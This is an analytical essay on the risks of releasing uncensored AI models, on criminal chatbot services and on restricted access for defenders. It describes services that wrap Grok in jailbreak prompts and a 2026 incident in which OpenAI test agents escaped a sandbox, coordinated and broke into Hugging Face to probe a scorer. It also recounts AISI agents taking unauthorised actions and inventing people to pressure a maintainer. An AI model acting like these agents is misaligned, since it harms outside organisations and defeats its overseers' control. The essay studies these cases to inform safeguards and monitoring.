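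For the units to work, the capability gained is the rise in the chance that one attempt succeeds, the harm is the average loss from each extra success, and each user is assumed to make one attempt. The numbers below are invented. The first model is small and writes prompts to trick commercial chatbots, for which many jailbreaks are already published. The second is a hacking agent as good as the best closed models, but few criminals could afford to run it.

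| | Attack-prompt writer | Hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users reached | 2,000 | 20 |
| Chance of success with the best substitute | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of success with the new model | 35% | 35% |
| Capability gained | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Harm per extra success | $50 | $5 million |
| Marginal risk | $5,000 | $30 million |

The agent reaches a hundredth as many people as the chatbot but adds 6,000 times as much expected harm. Most of the difference comes from how much of the harm would have happened anyway, since a tricked chatbot typically produces something like a phishing email that an uncensored model would have written.

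The small model's figure depends heavily on its assumptions, though. Using the 65-point gain over earlier methods that Limbach and colleagues measured raises it from $5,000 to $65,000. If the chatbot it tricks can also write working exploits, so that each extra success costs someone $20,000 instead of $50, the total is $26 million, almost as much as the agent's. The harm an attacker model can do depends mainly on what its targets can do. It grows whenever a company puts a stronger model behind the same safeguards and falls when the company repairs the weakness.

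Suppose somebody publishes a second hacking agent, exactly as good as the first. The 20 people already using the first one gain nothing, as the argument implies. But if the second agent comes as a cheap hosted service, it may reach 30 criminals who could never get the first one running. Their best substitute still gives them a 5% chance, so the second agent adds 30 × 0.30 × $5 million, or $45 million. That is more than the original release added, even though the second agent has no new abilities.

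The expression leaves out harm to users without malicious intent, such as someone who follows bad medical advice or a suicidal person whom a chatbot encourages. Williams and colleagues point out that these harms grow with the number of people using less protected models, however many such models already exist. The expression also leaves out the benefits to defenders, which could make a release worthwhile even when its marginal risk is high.

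### Small additions that build up

Suppose each of 15 successive releases raises a criminal's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the model before it. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together the releases raise the chance from 5% to 35%, the same increase as the single hacking agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of risk as a stable point of comparison for each addition.

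Companies' own rules can speed up the process. In October 2025 Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, an open release of a dangerous model could weaken the safeguards on other companies' models, and comparing the release with its substitutes would miss this effect.

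The blog post *marginal risk is bs* rejects this approach. It compares AI developers to laboratories doing dangerous virus research. If one laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct does not become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. The post also estimates that with three to ten leading developers, each would account for between a tenth and a third of the total risk, which is not negligible.

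A commenter showed that this estimate can be too high, and the author accepted the correction. If each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so, then two developers give an 86.4% chance of catastrophe and three give 89.3%. The third adds less than 3 points, but only because the first two have already made catastrophe likely, so a low marginal risk can be a sign of a very high total risk. The example is about far larger dangers than a downloadable chatbot, but the arithmetic applies to any harm that several people could cause independently.

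An Astral Codex Ten essay argues for less concern about gradual increases, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and governments will react strongly after the first small attack. The essay acknowledges that attacks may be too rare, and progress too fast, for a small one to come first. Governments can then restrict later releases and the companies that host models, but the weights that made the first attack possible will still be on people's computers, along with any stronger ones published in the meantime.

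## What malicious actors do with uncensored models

The marginal risk of a release depends on how many people would misuse the model and what they would do with it. Some evidence comes from the software people build on uncensored models and the services criminals sell. Cases in which investigators trace harm to a particular model would be stronger evidence, but they are scarce, and most involve ordinary commercial chatbots.

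### What people build

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that run on an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. An AI classifier, whose decisions no human checked, marked 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software 16% each. The rest included erotic role-play, erotic fiction and coding tools.

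The "explicitly malicious" label covers applications designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and those whose content specifically exploits the missing safeguards. This is broad enough that it could include penetration testers' tools, which are also designed for hacking. About 263 of the applications are cybersecurity tools, and if the classifier had counted them all as malicious, they would make up nearly two-thirds of the 411. It probably didn't, but even a modest number of such mistakes would change the 25% considerably. The classifier could also have missed some malicious applications, since someone who builds a chatbot for fraud has good reason to describe it as general-purpose.

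Most of these applications seem to have few users. Together they have about 11,600 GitHub stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks), or roughly seven each. The 109 applications built on one popular producer's models have 4,264 of those stars, so the others average fewer than five. But stars mostly measure interest among programmers, and another 110 applications mention Telegram, a messaging service where an automated account can offer an uncensored model to people who never visit GitHub.

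Lin and colleagues identified 188 web applications through seven directories of AI tools and found that 52 of them used uncensored models. They also found 229 such applications on GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums. On the forums, people mainly wanted uncensored models for erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking.

The 313 applications in these totals are not all criminal enterprises. Lin and colleagues count erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities. That classification is right for sexual material about children, which they also found, but erotic fiction written by and for adults is lawful in many countries. Their definition of "uncensored" also includes models that never had safeguards, so an application could qualify just by running on an ordinary base model.

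At least one of the erotic services seems to make good money. Muah.AI reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If all of them paid, it would take in about $280,000 a month. The number of forum listings probably understates criminal use, because people who build their own chatbots don't need to buy one. Lin and colleagues found experienced users teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for paid criminal chatbots.

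Lawful companies also sell uncensored models. Venice.ai commissioned one from the maker of a well-known family of uncensored models and offers it alongside mainstream models. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use Venice.ai's service or the commissioned model, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a notorious criminal chatbot. Other people have published 73 repackaged copies of the model, and Venice.ai can't see what anyone does with those.

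### What criminals sell

In August 2026 the security firm Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for Luciferus, a subscription chatbot offered as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have a proprietary 120-billion-parameter model. Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that Luciferus is built on Alibaba's open Qwen models. Its researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and it replied with code and an explanation in Russian. They didn't run the code, so they don't know whether it works.

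Kriminal, another paid chatbot, operates on the ordinary web and appears in Google's results. Its operators told potential customers on a cybercrime network that it was not a jailbreak around another company's model. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security firm ThreatDown, checks this claim against the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers. The code showed that Kriminal mainly used Grok, the chatbot model from Elon Musk's xAI, with models from Mistral and Meta for specialist tasks. Kriminal also offered Claude for long documents, though the code didn't show how the operators got access to it. The service adds a jailbreak prompt to each request before passing it on.

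| | Luciferus | Kriminal |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's claim | Its own model with 120 billion parameters | Its own unrestricted AI |
| Researchers' finding | Possibly an open Qwen model | Mainly jailbroken Grok, with other companies' models |
| Monthly price | $35 to $75 on the forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website | Free tier, then $12.99 to $99 |

ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular criminal AI tools, but the service's own figures suggest a small business. Its homepage lists more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At the standard price of ten cents per message, that is about $1,840 in revenue. The operators may have made up both numbers, but sellers usually have a reason to inflate such figures.

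ThreatDown's description of the product as frontier AI is also somewhat overstated. The site's code lists versions of Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it answered Grok 4, but models often misidentify themselves, and ThreatDown treats the answer as only suggestive.

Criminal AI services commonly resell access to commercial models. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) reports that several of them, including WormGPT and Xanthorox, relied on models from legitimate companies such as Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In February 2026, Google found that Xanthorox was presented as an independent model but used jailbroken commercial ones. The practice dates back to at least February 2025. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and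 xAI* describes a tool, posted on a criminal forum that month, that consisted of Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards.

A service built on a jailbroken commercial model can lose that model overnight if the supplier closes its account or fixes the weakness behind the jailbreak. Sophos expects services like Luciferus to last longer for this reason. ThreatDown is less hopeful about shutting down resellers, because each supplier sees only its own part of the business and a seller can replace any part it loses. A seller could replace Grok with an uncensored open model, so better safeguards on commercial chatbots might push some sellers towards uncensored models. The small number of services that use them today is therefore weak evidence that there will be few in future.

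### Mainstream models or uncensored ones

Criminals still go to considerable trouble to use mainstream models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes state-backed hackers and criminals who automatically register disposable accounts and pool them to hide who is using them. Like everyone else, they use AI most often for research and solving technical problems. Sophos found sellers on underground markets offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

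Others steal access. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses data that was stolen from 5,871 infected computers and appeared on Telegram in August 2026. The data included thousands of working logins to technology and AI companies, and dozens of valid keys that let software use a company's services. People would have little reason to trade in such access if a free uncensored model worked equally well.

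Uncensored models also offer criminals privacy. ThreatDown points out that when a model runs on a criminal's own computer, no company can read the prompts or close the user's account. In its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), the security firm Flashpoint says that criminals now have the skills and software to run customised models on their own machines. This is plausible, since such models are easy to install, but it leaves open how many criminals do so.

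Many hackers may need neither a jailbroken commercial model nor an uncensored one. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told reporters that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek, according to NDTV. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the hackers like it mainly because it is fairly capable and cheap to run. It also has very weak safeguards against hacking, so they have few refusals to remove. TeamT5's chief analyst said that Western models are "highly sought-after" but take much more effort to bypass. His account suggests that refusals hinder attackers, who respond by moving to models that refuse less.

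Attackers use both commercial and open-weight models to research vulnerabilities, build prototype attacks and develop malware, according to SecurityBrief Asia's coverage of Google's September report. "Open-weight" here includes ordinary models with their refusals intact, so it is unclear how many of the attackers used uncensored ones.

### What the companies can't see

AI companies mainly see misuse of their own products and have no record of what someone asks an uncensored model running at home. Google sees somewhat more because it also investigates computer break-ins for clients.

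A simple calculation shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that companies detect 30% of the attacks that use commercial models, while investigators identify the model in only 2% of attacks that use uncensored ones. Both rates are invented, but the second is surely much lower than the first. If p is the true share of attacks that use commercial models, the share among the known cases is:

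known commercial share = 0.30p ÷ (0.30p + 0.02(1 − p))

| True share using commercial models | Share among known cases |
|---|---|
| 80% | 98% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 79% |

Under these assumptions, if criminals used uncensored models half the time, we would expect 94% of reported cases to involve commercial models. The reports are good evidence that misuse of commercial models is common, but not that misuse of uncensored models is rare.

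Evidence from the attacker's side avoids part of this problem, because ThreatDown would have found an uncensored model in Kriminal's code as easily as it found Grok. But services that advertise are not typical either, and a criminal who quietly runs a free model has no website to inspect.

### Harm in cybercrime

The most detailed accounts of damage come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it chose these cases because they were notable, not typical. In one, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and military. Claude rewrote their malware whenever security software detected it.

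Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Attackers also stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

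All of these operations used versions of Claude with their refusals intact. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the attackers used weaker ones. The cases also show that hackers can do great damage without an uncensored model, at least until they are detected.

It is harder to say how much of the damage was due to AI. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by asking whether AI let the attackers work faster, reach more victims or get further into each victim's systems. This is a reasonable way to describe a case, but there is no similar group working without AI to compare the attackers with. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts and extortion.

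Investigators outside the AI companies often cannot identify which model criminals used. Google's May report describes what its researchers believe is the first "zero-day" attack that criminals developed with AI. Such an attack exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google told the maker before the criminals could use the attack widely. The researchers inferred that AI had written the code because it included tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. They do not think the criminals used Gemini, but another commercial model or an open one could have written the code, and a finished program rarely shows which.

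Even where investigators know which model was used, people often carried out the decisive steps themselves. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who set DeepSeek to find targets and start attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. In early 2026 an attacker with no experience of industrial systems used commercial models in a break-in at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. ThreatDown reports that one model identified the utility's control system as critical infrastructure and recommended attacking it, without being asked to look for such a system. The model evidently helped the attacker find a dangerous target, but the attempt on the control system failed.

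Criminals' use of autonomous attacks changed quickly during 2026. In June, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* found that attackers were using AI to speed up routine work such as writing phishing emails, and were adopting fully autonomous hacking more slowly than many had expected. In September, Google still saw an incremental shift, but in November it announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived.

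*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found a criminal's server running a system that studies software updates to learn which flaws they repair, then attacks computers that haven't installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. Its chief analyst said that attackers still mostly exploit known flaws that nobody has fixed, but faster and on a larger scale.

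An attack on a known software flaw doesn't require a highly capable model, because the update that fixes the flaw reveals much of how to exploit it, but the model must keep going without refusing. A moderately capable uncensored model could therefore be most useful to criminals in these attacks, and the capability gap between open and closed models protects potential victims least against them.

### Terrorism

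Tech Against Terrorism's pilot test covered 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. Around a third of all responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary search would find.

The two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, account for only a small part of that problem. If each model responded to about the same number of requests, the other 25 failed to fully refuse about 39% of the time. In 15% of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. The safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so openness did not separate the safest models from the rest.

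The wording of the request made a large difference. The researchers asked for the same material with a stated intention to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher. Compliance rose from 17% when they stated a harmful intention to 42% when they asked as a researcher. A stripped model would therefore be at least five times as willing as the average model in the pilot to help a terrorist who is open about their aims, but little more than twice as willing to help one who claims to be a researcher. Removing refusals adds less for people who already know how to get round them.

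Each request in the pilot was a single message, with no jailbreak, follow-up or second attempt, and the researchers covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on their list. They therefore describe the results as lower bounds. That is fair for how often models comply, but compliance rates don't measure harm. The researchers say nine models produced accurate, usable material, but a stripped model that answers everything may get some answers wrong.

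Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real cases. By July 2026 it had listed more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI had served as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The figures cover AI in general and don't show that any of the attackers used an uncensored model. They also don't show that AI caused the deaths, since an attacker who asked a chatbot for advice might have killed the same people without it. But the count lags behind events, because cases usually become public only after an arrest or prosecution.

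Three security researchers, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, argued in 2026 that generative AI helps terrorists work more efficiently but does not transform what they can do. They think many of the predicted threats are based on worst-case reasoning rather than observed use. Terrorists have tended to choose technology that is cheap, simple, easy to get and easy to adapt, which is why exotic weapons are rare.

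Tech Against Terrorism's director accepts most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because an uncensored model on a private computer is cheap, simple and adaptable, and no company can monitor it or cut it off. He also thinks the sceptics look for a single decisive piece of information when the danger may build up over a long conversation. A model that never supplies bomb-making instructions could still correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt or make an isolated person feel that somebody takes the plan seriously.

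His reply works better for small models than for powerful ones. A model that fits on a cheap laptop meets the sceptics' criteria, but its technical help is limited. A stripped version of Kimi K3 would contain far more technical knowledge, but it is neither cheap nor simple to run unless somebody offers it as a service. Encouragement doesn't require much ability, so that part of his argument applies to small models too.

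Efficiency also matters much more in fraud than in terrorism. If AI halves the work in a phishing campaign, a gang can run two campaigns for the effort of one and may find roughly twice as many victims. Halving the time a terrorist spends on research does not double the number of attacks, because few people are willing to carry one out. The sceptics' finding is therefore somewhat reassuring about terrorism, but the same finding about criminals would mean a large increase in harm.

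### How far open models lag behind

When UK and US government institutes tested the models in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

A small difference in reliability can produce a gap of that size. Suppose every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. If a model completes each step with probability p, the average number of steps it completes is:

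average steps = p(1 − p³²) ÷ (1 − p)

An average of 17 steps corresponds to p of about 95.8%, so Kimi K3 would fail about one step in 24. An average of 28.5 corresponds to about 99.3%, so the American models would fail about one in 140. The real steps differ in difficulty, and K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while this calculation predicts about a quarter. But the calculation shows why an open model can be nearly as good as a closed one at any single task and still be much worse at running an attack alone.

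The gap gives less protection against skilled attackers than against unskilled ones, who can't complete a step themselves when the model fails. A skilled attacker who does the one step in 24 where the model fails can get much further than the model would alone. The hacker in Unit 42's case worked in roughly this way, leaving the search for targets to DeepSeek and doing the hardest part by hand.

The July figures are out of date. In October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did more than twice as well as K3 in the company's own hacking test. Closed models have also improved, so the gap could now be wider or narrower than it was in July. ThreatDown predicted in mid-2026 that models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would reach criminal markets in about six months. ThreatDown sells protection against such attacks, but Moonshot's result makes the forecast more plausible than it looked at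 the time.

Criminals don't necessarily use the best downloadable model. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 by August, and its researchers think it costs too much for hackers to run. The strongest closed models are also hard for criminals to use, since ordinary customers can't switch off the outer safeguards as the institutes did. In 2026, criminals have mostly chosen between a cheaper commercial model that sometimes refuses and an open one that is somewhat less capable. That could change without any new release if the largest open models became cheaper to run, or if a hosted service removed their safeguards and rented them out.

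## Whether restricted access is safe and serves defenders

The companies that build the strongest closed models, and a few government testers, can switch off the models' outer safeguards. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with those safeguards off broke into Hugging Face. The case for restricted access depends on companies keeping such models under control and on vetting getting them to the defenders who need them, and the break-in tests both.

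### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test that academics had published in May. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that it contains 898 tasks based on real software flaws, and that a model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. To find the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models also had "reduced cyber refusals". The models worked inside a sandbox, a sealed environment with no direct connection to the internet.

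Some of the agents found a previously unknown flaw in software the sandbox relied on, and used that software to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Between July 11 and July 13 they got into part of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Nearly all of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

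Nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first reported that the models were trying to get the test's answers. METR found that they could already produce an answer to any task, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in gained them nothing.

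Very hard tasks seem to have triggered this. According to OpenAI's August technical report, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

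Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led security staff to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. The agents then overloaded the shared software and caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. It did not connect the attack with its own models until July 20.

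### What the missing safeguards contributed

The incident is only indirect evidence about helpful-only models, because neither model involved was helpful-only. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public model that OpenAI ran without its classifiers. METR understood that the research model wasn't helpful-only either, though OpenAI removed some details of that model's training from METR's published report.

Refusals guard against harmful requests, but these agents had been given a legitimate task and went far outside it. Their written reasoning shows that some recognised this. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent that left the group calls the others' conduct "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over attacking Hugging Face, then carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours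 when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

A helpful-only model might well have been worse. These agents followed one another's orders, and a model trained to comply with every request would presumably be easier for another agent to recruit, especially since most of the helpful-only models the Anthropic fellows tested ignored instructions to refuse.

OpenAI has since tested what its usual protections would have done:

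| Protection | What OpenAI found afterwards | Compatible with a hacking test? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous hacking requests | Would have flagged the models' work on the ExploitGym tasks | No |
| The instructions and software around its public products | Can make attacks on out-of-scope systems over 100 times rarer | Yes, though scores might fall |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions | Yes |
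| Automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | Yes |

The test consists of writing attacks, so the classifiers would have flagged the assigned work as well as the escape, and leaving them on would have made the measurement impossible. OpenAI could have kept the other three protections and still learned most of what it wanted to know. The incident is therefore a much stronger argument for monitoring tests than for keeping refusals on during them.

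OpenAI's findings are probably optimistic, because it improved its monitoring using behaviour it already knew had occurred. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on June 27. Even the hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. If it had applied to each of the 700 attackers independently, about seven would have remained, and a single agent found both the working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Still, far fewer agents would have been left to build on that discovery.

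### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it now runs high-risk code in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation and no route to the internet. It requires monitoring the written reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff are paged at any hour for the most serious alerts and are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff on call in June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

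OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken or impossible task and stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and in August was still holding back its largest planned training run.

Instructions alone are unlikely to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But METR, which studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, says the prompt clearly told them to use only the intended flaw, and that they went to great lengths to get around this instruction.

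OpenAI deserves credit for giving METR the agents' unedited reasoning and inviting the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. But it also set the dates they could examine and could remove anything that wasn't public. The investigators write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

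The strongest point in favour of restriction is that, within days of understanding the problem, OpenAI could shut down the research model, encrypt it and cut off its own researchers' access. Nobody could have done that with a published model. However, the model attacked Hugging Face even though its weights never left OpenAI. Restricting who may use a model protects against malicious users, and no malicious user was behind this attack.

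### A vetted tester's own incident

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's testers at AISI had a similar experience. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that they ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers, as its arrangement with them allows, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in all against real people and organisations.

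Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI noticed on July 28, stopped everything within about an hour and found no evidence of real harm. Errors in some prompts had led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but AISI found the same behaviour in runs with sound instructions.

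The misbehaviour began on July 25, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what its agents had done. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires a reason for granting such access and is building monitoring that can block actions during a test. Axios reports that Anthropic also found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations.

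These incidents complicate proposals to give more outsiders models with fewer safeguards. A company can keep the weights on its own servers, but an agent acts through the tester's computers, so the tester has to contain it. OpenAI and AISI are among the best-equipped organisations in the field, and both fell short. A small university group would probably find containment harder. Public release would not solve the problem, because anyone could then run an equally capable agent without monitoring. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

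### What blocked Hugging Face's defenders

Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion that its staff had detected with the help of AI. To work out what the attackers had done, staff had to analyze the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events. The company explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that leading commercial models rejected this material because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Using GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the company finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

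METR's investigators had the same problem while studying the same attack. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts and ran into its hacking classifiers. OpenAI switched the classifiers off for them, which METR calls crucial to its work, and also supplied a version without safeguards. OpenAI could make such an exception quickly because it had invited the investigators and they were on its premises.

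When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it didn't know who was responsible and suggested that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. The main attacker was instead a closed model run by the company that built it.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is good evidence for keeping capable open-weight models available, but it gives no reason to strip their refusals, at least for reading logs. GLM-5.2 is an ordinary open-weight model with its refusal training in place. Running it locally let Hugging Face avoid a provider's outer filters, which suggests that those filters had been the main obstacle. GLM-5.2 might refuse more often if a team needed it to write an attack.

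Hugging Face said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before an emergency. Willison goes further and calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. Access was unequal, since only one side's models had their safeguards off. But Hugging Face could buy access to the leading models like any other customer; it lacked permission to use them on this material.

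### What vetting can add

Vetting addresses the problem directly, because it tells the provider who is asking. Suppose that a share *a* of the people who submit attack logs are attackers, that helping one of them does harm *H*, and that helping a defender is worth *B*. Answering does more good than harm if:

(1 − a) × B > a × H

In an invented example, 5% of the people making a request are attackers, answering a defender has a benefit of 1, and answering an attacker does a harm of 50. The expected benefit is 0.95 and the expected harm is 2.5, so the provider should block the request. If checks on identity and purpose reduce the share of attackers to 0.1%, the benefit is about 1 and the harm about 0.05, so the provider should answer. Reducing the harm each attacker can do could also make answering worthwhile. An attacker probably gains less from a summary of a past attack than from a new exploit,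 so a classifier that could separate the two kinds of request would let through many unvetted defenders.

Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack. Had it enrolled in advance, the reduced refusals for verified defenders would probably have covered this work, since OpenAI intended them for tasks such as analysing malware. Applying during an attack is less reliable, because OpenAI reviews each application and says that approval is not automatic. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days. On that schedule, if Hugging Face had applied on July 11, when the agents first got into its servers, it might not have heard until July 13, the day it shut them out.

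Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident for heads of security, writes in a post for SANS, a security training institute, that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He also warns that the agents left behind notes to themselves and test code that responders could not tell apart from real malware. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure as a precaution. A model that helps in such an investigation has to be good at telling real damage from leftover notes and test code, and a team can find out whether it is only by trying it beforehand.

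Hugging Face also needed to keep the data on its own systems, which enrolment would not have allowed. The logs referred to live credentials, and using a hosted model would have sent them to its provider. Hugging Face hasn't named the models it tried. If one was OpenAI's, as Willison guesses, Hugging Face was sending evidence of the attack to the company whose AI was responsible, though neither company knew it.

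### Who gets left out

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes a programme based on the premise that capabilities should reach defenders broadly while access scales "with trust, validation, and safeguards". The first participants included open-source security teams and vulnerability researchers as well as large companies, but lone researchers still can't reach the upper tiers.

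Some people can't get verified. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user says that the outside identity service approved them but OpenAI's programme still turned them down, and that support staff couldn't find out why. The same person had been verified instantly for "CVP", apparently Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user, who pays £90 a month, had waited almost a week without learning why they were refused. ChatGPT kept flagging their attempts to check their own code, and they had become afraid to ask it about security in case OpenAI closed their account.

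People who got in without trouble have little reason to post on a help forum, so the threads don't show how common such failures are. But they are consistent with what OpenAI has published. The company has admitted a technical fault in its identity checks, and it tells applicants that its support staff can't override a decision. A security worker who is wrongly refused therefore has no one to appeal to. If a refusal makes people avoid security questions altogether, their software is less safe.

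Small firms also have trouble with the alternative of running a model themselves. Under Hugging Face's announcement, one reader asked whether a company without expensive servers could do the same with a much smaller Qwen model or would be helpless. Another replied that four small "Spark" machines were enough to run GLM-5.2 for this purpose. Many companies can afford that, but someone still has to set up the machines and know how to use the model in an investigation.

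Even public bodies can get access late. According to Tech Brew (2026), members of an online chat group got hold of Anthropic's Mythos in April before CISA, the US agency that protects civilian government networks, did.

Defenders outside the United States also worry that the US government can cut off their access to a model. In June it temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable. Willison thinks officials had not understood that Fable, the general-release version, is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn flaws into attacks. Security teams that depended on the hosted model had no say in the ban, whatever their credentials. Downloaded weights can't be withdrawn in the same way, so governments and companies abroad have a practical reason to prefer downloadable models even when they are somewhat weaker.

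Better identity checks would not help academics who study jailbreaks or dangerous biological knowledge, because the programmes don't cover that work.

### Unauthorised users

The chat group's access to Mythos is the clearest documented failure of a restricted release. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, one member was an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access, together with information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the training company Mercor, to guess where the model was. The group gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would have Mythos, and was still using the model about two weeks later.

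The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report that the group had got in through a supplier's systems, and that it had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. The model remained on machines that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so the company could in principle shut the intruders out once it knew about them. Judging by its public response, it seems to have learned of them from journalists.

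Anthropic later found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, which is some evidence that restriction works. However, that finding depends on the company recognising misuse, and unauthorised use of the same family of models seems to have gone unnoticed for two weeks.

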